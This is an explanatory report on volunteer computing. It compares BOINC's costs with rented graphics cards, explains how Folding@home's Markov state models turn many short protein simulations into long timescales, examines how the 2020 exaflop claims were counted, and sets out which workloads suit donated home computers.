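Anderson estimated that a typical BOINC project cost its scientists about $100,000 a year, and that several projects of this size averaged about one petaflop each. He compared this with renting computers from Amazon, each providing 50 billion FLOP/s for $0.24 an hour. One petaflop would take 20,000 of them and cost $42 million a year, or 420 times as much. But the price and speed came from a 2010 study, so they were already eight years old.

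Rented graphics cards have changed this comparison, and the result now depends on the precision of the arithmetic, meaning how many bits the computer uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, a card made for data centres, has a rated peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so 15 of them reach one petaflop. Taking $2 an hour per card as a round figure for 2026, a year costs

15 cards × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $263,000

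This is 2.6 times the cost of the volunteer project, not 420 times. In 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific programs need, the card's standard peak is 34 trillion FLOP/s, so a petaflop takes 30 cards and about $526,000 a year. The calculation favours renting, because it uses the card's peak speed while the volunteer figure is an estimate of delivered work. If a 32-bit program reached only 30% of peak, it would need 50 cards and about $876,000 a year. If every card ran at its 32-bit peak, renting would be cheaper than the volunteer project at prices below about $0.76 an hour.

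AI programs can often use 16-bit arithmetic, at which one H100 peaks at almost a petaflop and would cost about $17,500 a year to rent. Newer home graphics cards are also much faster at 16-bit arithmetic, so renting doesn't necessarily beat volunteers by a factor of six. A fair comparison would have to measure both at that precision.

Volunteer computing is also cheap for scientists because the volunteers pay for the electricity. At the 2018 average, it took about 7,500 devices to supply one petaflop. If each used an extra 100 watts for 60% of the time, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the volunteers together would have paid about $590,000 a year. That is more than the cost of renting the 15 cards, assuming they ran at their full rated speed. Newer home computers do more work per watt, but Anderson's $100,000 still leaves out the volunteers' electricity.

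### BOINC's size over time

Volunteer computing has become faster while losing volunteers. Heien and colleagues put its total speed at over 7 petaflops in November 2010, and Anderson's figure for 2018 is about 13 times as high. Over a longer period, Anderson says, the number of volunteers fell from around a million in 1999–2001 to about 200,000.

By November 2021, BOINC's published totals had fallen to about 34,000 active participants, whose 136,000 computers together averaged 20 petaflops. SETI@home had stopped sending out work the year before. The 2018 and 2021 counts may define an active computer differently, but they suggest that the pool lost about four-fifths of both its computers and its total speed in three years. The average computer delivered about 148 billion FLOP/s, only slightly more than in 2018.

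Individual projects were small in 2026. MilkyWay@home's *View breakdown by BOINC version* listed 11,618 active Windows computers in June. GPUGRID, which relies on graphics cards, listed 1,390 Windows and 364 Linux computers in its own *View breakdown by BOINC version* (2026). BOINC Projects' *BOINC Central* gives 1,139 active computers in February for a project that Anderson runs. Those computers delivered 5.7 trillion FLOP/s using ordinary processors, or about 5 billion each. Adding up the projects' counts would not give a total for BOINC, because one computer can work for several projects.

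Some project pages give much larger numbers, but these count everyone who has ever joined. World Community Grid's *By project* (2026) gives all-time totals of 7.7 million devices and 820,000 members. Not all of the remaining volunteers' machines are ordinary home PCs. NumberFields@home's *Top computers* ranks a desktop with two gaming graphics cards first and a 96-processor machine with four data-centre cards second.

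*Web-based volunteer distributed computing for handling time-critical urgent workloads* attributes the decline to the need to install a program, and proposes running the work in a web browser instead. Anderson replies that browser-based systems already existed and never became widely used, partly because people eventually close the window. He thinks the problem was BOINC's own model. Each project had to build its own software and attract its own volunteers, with no guarantee that anyone would come, and existing volunteers tended to stay with the projects they already knew. Intel, HTC and Samsung all promoted their own versions of BOINC without producing a significant lasting increase. In *A brief history of BOINC*, Anderson says that computing done through BOINC contributed to more than 1,000 research papers, but that BOINC succeeded only "to some extent" in its aim of bringing the worldwide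 public into science.

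## Folding@home and the building of long simulations from short ones

SETI@home could split up its recordings because each piece could be analyzed independently. Folding@home began with a calculation that looks much harder to divide, because it simulates a protein's movements in billions of tiny steps, each starting from the result of the one before.

### A calculation that has to run in order

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape and keeps moving afterwards. These movements can expose or hide places where a drug might attach. Scientists simulate the movements with a technique called molecular dynamics. A computer stores the position and velocity of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. It calculates the force on each atom, moves all the atoms slightly, and repeats the process.

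The steps must be very short because atoms vibrate quickly. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020) used steps of 4 femtoseconds when preparing its simulations of coronavirus proteins. A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one microsecond takes 250 million steps and one millisecond takes 250 billion. Many movements that interest biologists last from microseconds to seconds.

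An early account of the project, *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), says that one processor could simulate about a nanosecond per day, so a microsecond would take almost three years and a millisecond about 2,700 years. Processors have improved, but *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021) gives only about 20 nanoseconds per day for a single core, or 137 years per millisecond.

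Dividing the atoms among home computers would not help, because atoms push and pull on each other and the computers would have to exchange positions at every step. If each exchange took 20 milliseconds, the low end of Ryabinin and Gusev's range for home machines, the delays alone would add up to 58 days per simulated microsecond and 158 years per simulated millisecond. A faster network could not solve this. Light takes a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres, so exchanges between two computers that far apart would still add almost eight years of delay per simulated millisecond.

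### Many short runs

Pande's group found a way around this by considering what happens during a long simulation. In the simplest case, an unfolded protein spends most of its time moving about without folding, until a chance combination of movements makes it fold quickly. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, explain that these chances to fold don't have to come one after another. Similarly, someone who wants to see a double six can throw a pair of dice a hundred times, or have a hundred people throw a pair once each.

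Suppose a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, and each computer simulates 20 nanoseconds starting from the unfolded chain. Each run has about a 0.2% chance (20 / 10,000 nanoseconds) of reaching the folded shape. Out of 10,000 runs, about 20 should fold, and scientists can estimate the 10-microsecond average from that proportion. The runs add up to 200 microseconds of simulation, so this method saves waiting time rather than computation. Voelz and colleagues report that researchers used Folding@home to predict the folding rate of a very small protein called BBA5, and that laboratory measurements agreed well with the prediction.

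The method fails when a protein has to pass through an intermediate shape. Suppose folding still takes 10 microseconds on average but now has two stages of 5 microseconds each. The probability that a 20-nanosecond run completes both stages is about 0.0008%. The same 10,000 runs would produce 0.08 folding events on average instead of 20, so the scientists would probably see none.

This turned out to be a common problem. Voelz and colleagues say that even the simplest proteins often had intermediate shapes that lasted much longer than a single run. In 2001 Shirts and Pande calculated that the full speed-up would return if all the other runs restarted from each new state that one run reached, but the runs would then no longer be independent.

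### Markov state models

The lasting solution was the Markov state model, which combines short runs that each cover a different part of the folding process. Pande's group published its first papers on these models in 2004. To build one, scientists collect the protein's shapes from all the runs and group similar ones into states. They then choose a fixed interval, called the lag time, and count how often a protein in one state is in each of the others one lag time later. They divide these counts by the number of observations from the starting state to get a table of probabilities, called the transition matrix.

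As an example, take a protein with three states, a lag time of 10 nanoseconds and 1,000 observations from each state:

| State now | Unfolded 10 ns later | Half-folded 10 ns later | Folded 10 ns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Half-folded | 0.020 | 0.970 | 0.010 |
| Folded | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

If p(t) lists the share of proteins in each state at time t, and T is the matrix, the shares one lag time τ later are

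p(t + τ) = p(t) T

Suppose every protein starts unfolded. After 10 nanoseconds, 1% are half-folded and none are folded. After 20 nanoseconds, 1% of that 1%, or 0.01%, are folded. Repeating the multiplication gives 17% folded after 1 microsecond and 56% after 4 microseconds, and the share eventually settles at 77%.

The matrix also gives the average folding time. Let U be the average time to reach the folded state from the unfolded state, and H the average time from the half-folded state, both in nanoseconds. In each case, 10 nanoseconds pass and the protein then continues from wherever it is:

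U = 10 + 0.99U + 0.01H

H = 10 + 0.02U + 0.97H

The solution is H = 3,000 and U = 4,000, so folding takes 4 microseconds on average. Each observation used to calculate this lasted only 10 nanoseconds, and no run had to go from unfolded to folded.

Researchers usually look for the slowest processes in the matrix's eigenvalues, which here are 1, 0.9965 and 0.9625. The eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to the final mixture. Each of the others is the factor by which one kind of departure from that mixture shrinks in each lag time. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a timescale of −τ / ln λ, which gives about 2.9 microseconds for the slow process and 0.26 microseconds for the fast one. The slow timescale is shorter than the folding time because it reflects unfolding as well.

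Voelz and colleagues describe a model of NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids that takes about a millisecond to fold. They grouped its shapes into 100,000 small states, then merged these into 2,000 larger ones. They saw only a few complete folding events, but the model let them work out many possible routes from overlapping pieces of simulation. The ten most common routes together accounted for only about a quarter of the folding.

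A Markov state model assumes that a protein's next move depends only on its current state, not on how it got there. This is never exactly true, because a state contains many slightly different shapes, and a protein that has just entered may be likely to go straight back out. A longer lag time, the interval between the model's steps, reduces the influence of how the protein entered the state, but it also requires longer runs and hides fast movements. The NTL9 researchers tested the assumption by building models with lag times from 1 to 32 nanoseconds. Beyond about 10 nanoseconds, the slowest timescale levelled off at about a millisecond, close to the folding time measured in experiments.

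### Choosing where to start the next runs

The weak point of the three-state example is its bottom row, which depends on a single departure from the folded state in 1,000 observations. If there had been two, the model's final folded share would be 63% instead of 77%. The estimated folding time would not change, because it doesn't use that row. More runs from the folded state would therefore improve only the estimate of the folded share.

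Adaptive sampling takes advantage of this by choosing starting points according to what the scientists want to learn. They run a batch of simulations, build a Markov state model from all the data so far, rank the states by how useful a new run from each would be, and start the next batch from the highest-ranked states. Extra runs from one state don't distort the transition matrix, because each row contains only the proportions of moves from one state.

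Voelz and colleagues report that simply ranking the least-visited states first can waste enormous amounts of computing on shapes a protein hardly ever takes. In 2015, Maxwell Zimmerman and Gregory Bowman, who now directs Folding@home, published FAST, a method that balances exploration against progress towards a particular feature, such as a wider opening.

For the coronavirus's spike protein, Zimmerman and colleagues used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to run 22 rounds of FAST, each with 22 simulations of 40 nanoseconds, or about 19 microseconds in total. Each round has to finish before the next can begin, so steady rented machines suit this stage better than volunteers' computers, which took from tens of minutes to a few days per work unit. The team then picked a wide variety of the shapes it had found and sent them to Folding@home as starting points for more than a millisecond of further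 simulation.

As with SETI@home, the volunteers' computers contacted only the project's servers, and only at the start and end of each work unit. The spike simulation had 442,881 atoms, including the water, so one snapshot of their positions and velocities takes about 11 megabytes if each number uses 4 bytes. A typical home connection today could upload that in about a second and a half.

A new algorithm made this workload suitable for home computers, though the network was still far too slow for the original calculation. Pande's group replaced one long simulation with a statistical question that many short ones could answer. This worked because a protein's motion soon stops depending on how it reached its current shape. Other step-by-step calculations may not have that property, so Folding@home's success doesn't mean they can be divided in the same way. The methods for training AI over slow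 connections rely on different ideas.

### What the coronavirus simulations found

During the pandemic, Folding@home's volunteers simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein motion. The simulations covered 36 molecular systems, including proteins from the coronavirus and related viruses as well as three human proteins. Each system accounted for between 0.2 and 11 milliseconds of the total.

The spike protein is the part of the virus that attaches to human cells. Its three receptor-binding domains fold down, which hides them from the immune system, but at least one has to lift before the spike can attach. Using Folding@home, Zimmerman and colleagues found that a domain could open much further than experimental images had shown. They contrasted this with two earlier sets of simulations, one of about 10 microseconds and the other of 2.5, neither of which had captured the opening. Rommie Amaro's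 laboratory also simulated it. *Probing Mechanisms of Binding and Allostery in the SARS-CoV-2 Spike* describes how the laboratory produced more than 300 opening pathways from 130 microseconds of simulation, using another method that relies on many short runs.

The wide opening could explain how an antibody called CR3022 attaches to a part of the spike that is normally covered. *A Cryptic Site of Vulnerability on the Receptor Binding Domain* had found that this part was easier to reach when several domains were up, but the antibody still collided with the rest of the spike in models based on fixed structures. In the simulations, a single domain could open far enough to expose this part. Scientists already knew that the antibody attached there, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

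A more direct test came in 2025. According to Folding@home's *Experimental confirmation of spike dynamics*, Zimmerman and a team at the company Generate designed an antibody for one of the hidden surfaces. Images of the antibody attached to the spike showed that the spike had opened enough for it to bind. This is good evidence that the spike can open that widely, but it does not show how often the spike does so without an antibody holding it open. The experimental team also included the scientist who had made the prediction.

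Zimmerman and colleagues also found that only one domain opened at a time. Experiments partly support this. *Cooperative multivalent receptor binding promotes exposure of the SARS-CoV-2 fusion machinery core* reports that spikes on intact virus particles most often had one domain open or none, but some had two or three.

The simulations also revealed cryptic pockets, hollows that appear only when a protein moves and where a drug might attach. The team listed 52 of them, including nine in human proteins, and counted some viral proteins both alone and as part of a larger complex. One pocket, in a viral protein called Nsp16, occurs across coronaviruses but not in similar human proteins, so a drug aimed at it might work against many coronaviruses with fewer side effects.

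These pockets have much less experimental support than the spike opening. Voelz and colleagues describe experiments that confirmed pockets found in earlier simulations, including one in an Ebola protein that had seemed to have no place for a drug to attach. None of the pocket experiments they describe involved a coronavirus protein. The earlier successes make the new pockets more credible, but they don't show how many of the 52 are real or useful.

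Folding@home also worked on drugs directly through the COVID Moonshot, an international effort to develop an antiviral without patents. The effort targeted the main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. Volunteers and chemists proposed compounds, and Folding@home estimated how tightly each would bind to the enzyme. These calculations take so much computing that researchers usually do only a few dozen at a time. Because each compound is a separate problem, Folding@home could screen tens of thousands, and laboratories made and tested the most promising.

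The Moonshot received a $10 million grant in September 2021 to move its best compounds towards preclinical studies. In March 2023 Voelz and colleagues wrote that compounds from the project were progressing towards clinical trials. Folding@home's *COVID-19* covers the spike research up to June 2025 but reports no Moonshot developments after the grant. Neither mentions a Moonshot drug that has reached patients. Meanwhile, Paxlovid, which blocks the same enzyme, became available to high-risk patients.

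### What one long simulation offers instead

A Markov state model contains only the shapes that at least one run has visited, so if every run misses an important movement, the model will omit it with no sign that anything is missing. FAST reduces this risk for the kind of movement the scientists choose to look for, but they have to make that choice themselves. The results also depend on the force field, the set of formulas and parameters that describes how atoms push and pull on each other. Zimmerman and colleagues tested the main protease with a different force field and found its pockets again.

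D. E. Shaw Research took the opposite approach with Anton, a supercomputer built specifically for molecular dynamics. Its processors exchange data fast enough to run a single very long simulation. This shows events in the order they happened, so scientists don't have to divide the protein's shapes into states or assume that its next state depends only on its current one. They may also notice a movement that nobody thought to look for.

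However, one long run may contain too few events to measure how often they happen. If a movement occurs once per millisecond on average, there is a 37% chance that a one-millisecond run won't include it. Voelz and colleagues say that conventional simulations of the spike on supercomputers or Anton 2, a later version of the machine, showed only small movements around the starting shape. They say FAST captured the wide opening with a similar amount of simulated time. They put the cost of the FAST simulations at about $70,000 and estimate that conventional ones would have cost well over $3 million.

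That comparison comes from three scientists closely involved with Folding@home, including its founder and its current director. It also provides little evidence about the value of home computers, since the FAST runs used rented machines and the saving came from choosing better starting points.

Each computer must also simulate the whole molecule, even in a short run. Better hardware has made this easier. *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing* reports that a simulation of a small plant virus that needed 256 supercomputer nodes in 2006 can now run on a single graphics card in a workstation. But *AI-Driven Multiscale Simulations Illuminate Mechanisms of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Dynamics* describes a virus simulation with 305 million atoms, almost 700 times as many as in Folding@home's spike simulation. At 24 bytes per atom, the positions and velocities alone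 would take more than 7 gigabytes, and a home computer would need hundreds of times as long for each step as it does for the spike.

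## The 2020 surge and how its exaflop was counted

Before the pandemic, Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices. Zimmerman and colleagues report that within three months it had over a million, and that its combined speed peaked at 1.01 exaflops. Folding@home announced a figure more than twice as high. Both totals came from multiplying the number of devices by an assumed speed per device.

### How the volunteers arrived

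On 10 March 2020, Folding@home (2020) told its volunteers that it hoped to start using newly released data on the coronavirus's proteins within days and had formed several new collaborations with other laboratories. Many people were stuck at home and wanted to help. By 19 March volunteer numbers had "skyrocketed", according to *Crowdsourced supercomputing project sets sights on coronavirus* (Strait, 2020), written for Washington University in St. Louis, where Gregory Bowman then worked. The hardware news site TweakTown reported that more than 400,000 volunteers had contributed in a single week that month.

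Computer enthusiasts also turned it into a contest. *AnandTech vs Tom's Hardware Folding@Home Coronavirus Race*, a forum post by biodoc, invited readers of the two hardware sites to compete against each other for four weeks from 18 March. Companies and organisations including Nvidia, the retailer Best Buy and the Spanish football league helped publicise the project.

The growth chart in Zimmerman and colleagues' paper shows cumulative users, including people who tried the program and gave up, so the "million" does not mean that a million computers were working at once. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduced the project's own table for 25 March, which listed 593,983 processors and 435,563 graphics cards as active, meaning that they had returned at least one work unit in the past 50 days. Together they come to 1.03 million, which may be the source of some claims of a million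 devices. If so, a gaming PC that used both its processor and its graphics card was counted twice.

Zimmerman and colleagues counted about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores at the peak, including only devices that took part within a three-day window. Processors averaged 7.8 cores each on 25 March, so 4.8 million cores would be roughly 600,000 processors.

### Where the exaflop came from

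Zimmerman and colleagues could not measure the pool's speed directly, because the volunteers' computers contacted the servers only at the start and end of each work unit. They assumed that each processor core performed 12.7 billion FLOP/s. For each graphics card they gave two rates, 1.672 trillion native FLOP/s and 3.53 trillion x86-equivalent FLOP/s. The native rate counts the operations the card performs, while the x86-equivalent rate counts the operations an ordinary PC processor would need to get the same result.

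| | Native petaflops | x86-equivalent petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 280,000 graphics cards | 468 | 988 |
| 4.8 million processor cores | 61 | 61 |
| Total | 529 | 1,049 |

The x86-equivalent total is within 4% of the published 1.01 exaflops, though the device counts are approximate. The native total is only about half an exaflop. Zimmerman and colleagues state that the published figure is x86-equivalent in the methods of both the 2020 preprint and the 2021 journal version, which use the same rates. The abstract and main text say only "exascale" or "exaflops".

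The two rates differ because one operation on a graphics card can replace several on an ordinary processor. A participant in *F@H OS Stats*, a thread on Folding@home's support forum, gave the example of a square root, which some hardware may calculate in one operation but an x86 processor cannot. Molecular simulations need square roots to find the distances between atoms. The conversion is useful for estimating how many ordinary processors the same simulation would need, but the cards did not perform the extra operations it counts. It would not apply to a program that mostly multiplies and adds, as AI training does.

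Graphics cards account for 88% of the native total and 94% of the x86-equivalent total. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* wrongly attributed the project's 1.5 exaflops to processors, with graphics cards as an addition.

Zimmerman and colleagues call their assumptions conservative, noting that a GTX 980, a graphics card released in 2014, can reach 5 trillion native FLOP/s, about three times the rate they assumed. But the pool's output also depended on how long each card ran, and a card that returned one work unit during the three days was counted as if it had run the whole time. If the machines were available 61% of the time, as SETI@home's were in 2006, the native average would fall to about 0.32 exaflops.

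The average could have been even lower, judging by BOINC, where graphics cards averaged at most 166 billion FLOP/s each in 2018. That is about a tenth of the native rate that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed. At that speed, 280,000 cards would deliver only 46 petaflops. This is probably too pessimistic for Folding@home, because the BOINC average includes cards in computers whose projects could not use them. Even so, half an exaflop is better treated as an estimate of the pool's capacity than as the computing it delivered.

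### Why Folding@home announced 2.4 exaflops

The higher figure, about 2.4 exaflops, comes from a Folding@home tweet of 13 April 2020, which Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) reproduces. The project said it was faster than the top 500 supercomputers combined, but did not say whether the figure was native or x86-equivalent. Its previous milestone, 1.5 exaflops on 25 March, was the x86-equivalent total on its statistics page, so the later figure probably was too. If so, the native total would have been about 1.2 exaflops.

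| Count | Period in which a device had to return work | Native petaflops | x86-equivalent petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics page, early March 2020 | 50 days | 47 | 99 |
| Statistics page, about 20 March | 50 days | 474 | 958 |
| Statistics page, 25 March | 50 days | 768 | 1,555 |
| Announcement, 13 April | Probably 50 days | About 1,200 (estimated) | About 2,400 |
| Zimmerman and colleagues' peak | 3 days | About 530 (calculated) | 1,010 |

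Most of the gap between 2.4 and 1.01 exaflops probably comes from the different periods. With a 50-day period, someone who installed the program in early March, completed one work unit and removed it the next day would still have counted in mid-April. Zimmerman and colleagues say the website used a longer period "for historical reasons". The longer period makes little difference when a pool is stable, but it can greatly inflate the total when hundreds of thousands of people are trying the program for the first time.

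The 25 March table shows how much the total depended on the number of devices. Multiplying its 435,563 graphics cards and 4.63 million cores by the rates in the paper gives 1,596 x86-equivalent petaflops, within 3% of the 1,555 the project reported, so the website must have used very similar rates. At those rates, 2.4 exaflops would need about 650,000 graphics cards, more than twice as many as Zimmerman and colleagues counted at the peak.

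Some volunteers recognised the problem at the time. In *Statistics (not the usual...)*, another thread on the support forum, one pointed out that the total measured Folding@home's capacity rather than the work it was doing. Some machines had left, others might have been counted twice, and some very large contributors had joined in March and quickly withdrawn. A second volunteer linked to a one-day count, which would exclude most of these but could not show which machines had run all day.

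A site administrator replied that the project estimated its speed from the operations needed to complete the returned work units. The project may have originally set the rates that way, but the 25 March total follows so closely from the number of devices that it is weak evidence of how much work each one finished.

Press reports sometimes mixed the two kinds of FLOP/s. HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push* described growth from 98.7 to 470 petaflops during March, which is almost fivefold, but the first figure was x86-equivalent and the second was native. Measured consistently, the total grew about tenfold.

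Zimmerman and colleagues reported that computing power increased around 100-fold overall, but the website's totals rose only about 24-fold between early March and 13 April. The early-March total may already include some of the surge, and it would also have been lower if it had covered three days instead of 50.

### The comparison with Summit

In early 2020 the fastest supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its theoretical peak was 200 petaflops, and it had achieved 148.6 petaflops on the LINPACK ranking test. Dividing 2.4 exaflops by the LINPACK result gives the roughly fifteenfold advantage reported in headlines. Zimmerman and colleagues compared their 1.01 exaflops with Summit's peak and got a factor of five, which falls to 2.6 if the native total is used.

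Even that comparison mixes two kinds of arithmetic. LINPACK rankings use 64-bit numbers, while the GTX 980's 5 trillion FLOP/s is its speed with 32-bit numbers. Summit's graphics chips run about twice as fast at 32 bits, which would put its peak near 400 petaflops. Folding@home's native 530 petaflops would be about a third higher than that, before allowing for home computers that were switched off.

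The larger difference is that Summit's 148.6 petaflops was measured on a single problem, while Folding@home's total is the sum of many computers working on separate problems. Summit's figure comes from LINPACK, which solves one enormous system of equations. This workload is tightly coupled, meaning that the processors must keep exchanging intermediate results. Folding@home has no LINPACK result, and home connections would be far too slow for the test.

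Adding up the computers' speeds is reasonable for the work Folding@home did. Its short simulations were independent, so 100,000 graphics cards in 100,000 homes could finish about as many as the same cards in one building, provided they ran for as long. In its April tweet, the project described itself as complementing Summit, which could use thousands of graphics chips on one short calculation, while Folding@home split longer calculations into smaller pieces and spread them around the world.

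Whether Folding@home was the first exaflop computer depends on the same distinction. The first version of the preprint *Citizen Scientists Create an Exascale Computer to Combat COVID-19* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020) called it the world's first. *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing* calls Frontier, Summit's successor, the first exaflop supercomputer. Frontier delivers about 1.19 exaflops from roughly 9,400 connected nodes with four graphics chips each, or about 38,000 chips in total. It can use them together on one problem, which Folding@home could never do with its 280,000.

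### Why many volunteers had nothing to do

By mid-March, volunteers were offering more computing than Folding@home could use. After one volunteer complained on the support forum that their graphics card had been idle for two days, a Folding@home administrator called the response to media coverage "a bit overwhelming". In the thread *out of work?????*, a volunteer who had taken part since the project began had received no work for 24 hours and said there had not been such a large shortage for a long time.

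That volunteer thought the servers were only part of the problem, because researchers also had to create new work units. The way Folding@home divides its simulations supports this explanation. Each run has to proceed in order, so the project sends it out as a series of work units, each starting where the last one stopped. A run can therefore occupy only one computer at a time. If researchers have set up 10,000 runs, only 10,000 computers can work on them at once, and any others have to wait until someone starts more runs.

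A new protein takes some preparation before it can be simulated. Zimmerman and colleagues obtained a structure for each protein, sometimes by modelling it on a related one, and filled in any missing parts. They then surrounded it with simulated water, adjusted the atoms to remove unrealistic strains and ran a nanosecond of simulation to let the system settle. Folding@home also normally tests new work units on small groups of volunteers before releasing them to everyone. The project's consortium had only eight laboratories to do all this, while the number of devices had grown more than thirtyfold. On 13 April, TechPowerUp's *Folding@Home Surpasses 2.4 Exaflops* (2020) reported that researchers were still scrambling to create enough simulations.

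The servers had to send out the work and store the results. If a million devices each returned one 10-megabyte result per day, the project would receive 10 terabytes a day. The incoming traffic alone would average more than 900 megabits per second, about nine times the capacity of the line SETI@home had filled. According to a 3 April notice from a statistics site, copied in *Update Extremeoverclocking --> Regarding all the Zeros* (2020), the team kept adding servers, but there were probably still far more idle computers than the new capacity could supply with work. The servers were so busy that updating the volunteers' scores had become a low priority.

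Folding@home relied heavily on companies to expand. Zimmerman and colleagues thank Amazon's cloud service AWS, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Cisco, VMware, the security company Avast and the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips for helping enlarge the server system. Pure Storage provided a system for the large datasets, and Seagate and Micron supplied more storage. Physicists at CERN and elsewhere helped manage the data, and the British research funder UKRI provided computers for analysing it. The volunteers' machines were free, but using them required a data-centre operation that a few university laboratories could not have built alone in a month.

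The extra volunteers still made the research much faster. Hackaday's *Behind the Scenes of Folding@Home* (2020) reported on 31 March that results that used to take weeks or months were coming back in days. Researchers therefore had to analyse data and prepare new work more often.

The shortages also make the exaflop figures less reliable. A computer that finished one work unit and then waited two days for another counted at full speed in the three-day total. The 50-day total could include computers that had been idle for weeks. An intruder who suddenly gained control of a million computers would face a similar shortage, since the machines would do nothing useful until somebody had prepared enough work and could collect the results.

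### How far the pool shrank

By 31 October 2025, Folding@home's published total had fallen to 24.8 x86-equivalent petaflops, or 12.9 native. This was about 1% of the total announced in April 2020 and a quarter of the total in early March 2020. These figures do not show how much of the decline happened in the first year.

The two totals also give a rough estimate of how many graphics cards remained. Processors count the same in both, so the 11.9-petaflop difference comes entirely from the cards. At the 2020 rates, each card adds about 1.86 trillion FLOP/s to the difference, which implies about 6,400 cards. The same calculation for 25 March 2020 gives 423,000, close to the 435,563 the project listed. The estimate for 2025 is less certain because Folding@home may have changed its rates. If it has kept them, the published total probably understates the pool's speed, since many newer cards are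 several times faster than those of 2014.

One team's record shows that output can hold up as people leave. *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (StefanR5R, 2026) reports that AnandTech's team had 1,481 active users on its busiest day, 19 April 2020. In January 2024 it had 83, yet it earned more points that month than in any other. Points don't measure computing directly, because Folding@home gives bonuses for returning work quickly. An enthusiast team also isn't typical of the whole pool.

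Folding@home was still running in 2026 and had plenty of varied work for its remaining volunteers. In the forum thread *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026), a participant searched their computers' logs and found that the machines had worked on 63 separate projects.

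## Which workloads suited donated machines and which did not

SETI@home and Folding@home succeeded because their scientists found ways to cut large calculations into pieces that one home computer could finish alone. Other scientists have tried the same with prime numbers, gravitational waves, the climate, particle accelerators and African rainstorms, with mixed results. Their experience suggests five tests for whether a workload suits scattered home computers.

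### The five tests

A suitable workload does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it moves over the network. If a computer performs S operations per second and its connection carries B bytes per second, the connection can keep up only when the work involves at least S / B operations per byte. The processors in Anderson's 2018 count averaged 16.5 billion FLOP/s per device. On a 60-megabit connection, which carries 7.5 million bytes per second, such a device needs work with at least 2,200 operations per byte. A graphics card running at 10 trillion FLOP/s needs about 1.3 million. SETI@home performed 16 million operations per byte, which was enough for either, but the requirement rises whenever processors improve faster than connections.

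Each work unit also has to fit in one machine's memory. A computer often runs a separate work unit on each processor core, and these units share the memory. Anderson's devices averaged 11.4 gigabytes and nearly six cores, or about 2 gigabytes per core. If every work unit needed 5 gigabytes, the average device could run only two at once, and most of its cores would be idle.

Work units should depend on each other as little as possible. A thousand independent one-hour work units take an hour on a thousand computers. If each unit needs the previous unit's result, they take at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, however many computers are available.

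Donated machines only suit work that can tolerate late or missing results. A server can resend a lost work unit, but some calculations need the result sooner. Random sampling tolerates losses best, because scientists can often ignore a few missing runs. They do have to check that the missing runs were not unusual, as they might be if a simulation tends to crash in extreme conditions.

Donated machines are best suited to problems whose answers take much less computation to check than to produce. Factoring is ideal, since a server can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second. If a check takes a fraction c of the original work, the pool uses 1 / (1 + c) of its effort for new work. That share falls to half when the only way to check an answer is to compute it again.

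### How the projects compare

| Workload | Arithmetic per byte | Memory | Independence | Late or missing results | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMPS | Very high | Small | Each number is a separate test | Server reassigns the number | Second test or a proof file |
| Einstein@Home | High, especially if computers reuse data files | Fits | Separate searches | Server reissues the search | Compare two results |
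| Rosetta@home, predicting structures | High | Fits | Separate random runs | A few lost runs hardly matter | Recalculate the energy of the shape |
| LHC@home, simulating beams | High | Fits | Separate groups of particles | Server reissues the work | Compare two results exactly |
| climateprediction.net | High, after discarding most output | Fits at coarse resolution | Separate runs, each very long | Long runs are often lost | Look at the spread of many runs |
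| One large high-resolution weather simulation | Low if split among homes | Too large for one computer | Neighbouring areas interact constantly | One lost computer stops the rest | Expensive to repeat |
| Analysis of recorded particle collisions | Often low | Varies | Good | Usually tolerable | Costs another large download |
| Answers within seconds | Varies | Varies | Often good | Very poor | Little time to compare results |

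GIMPS comes close to meeting every criterion. Its programs can use the Lucas–Lehmer test to find out whether 2^p − 1 is prime. The test starts with 4, and each round squares the current number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2^p − 1. The candidate is prime if the result is 0 after p − 2 rounds. For p = 5, the candidate is 31 and the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime.

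GIMPS tests whether numbers of the form 2^p − 1 are prime. Each round of a test starts by squaring the previous result, so splitting one test among home computers would be very slow. But GIMPS has a long list of candidates, and each computer can test a different one. For the record prime of 2024, p was 136,279,841, so the test took about 136 million rounds on a number that needs 17 megabytes to store. If each squaring takes roughly a billion operations, the whole test takes more than 10^17 operations. The server needs to send little more than the value of p. Even with 100 megabytes of other traffic, the computer would do over a billion operations for each byte transferred.

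Computers report finding a prime so rarely that GIMPS can rerun the test several times whenever one does. A wrongly rejected prime is harder to catch, so for years GIMPS had a second computer repeat the ordinary tests. Since 2020 its programs have been able to produce a proof file, which another computer can check with a small fraction of the original work.

Einstein@Home searches detector recordings for the faint, steady gravitational waves that spinning neutron stars should produce. It compares the same recordings with a huge number of possible signals, so one file can serve many work units. BOINC supports this kind of work with what Anderson calls locality scheduling. A computer keeps a large file after using it, and the server sends that computer more work that uses the file when possible. If a 100-megabyte file served 50 work units, the download would average 2 megabytes per unit.

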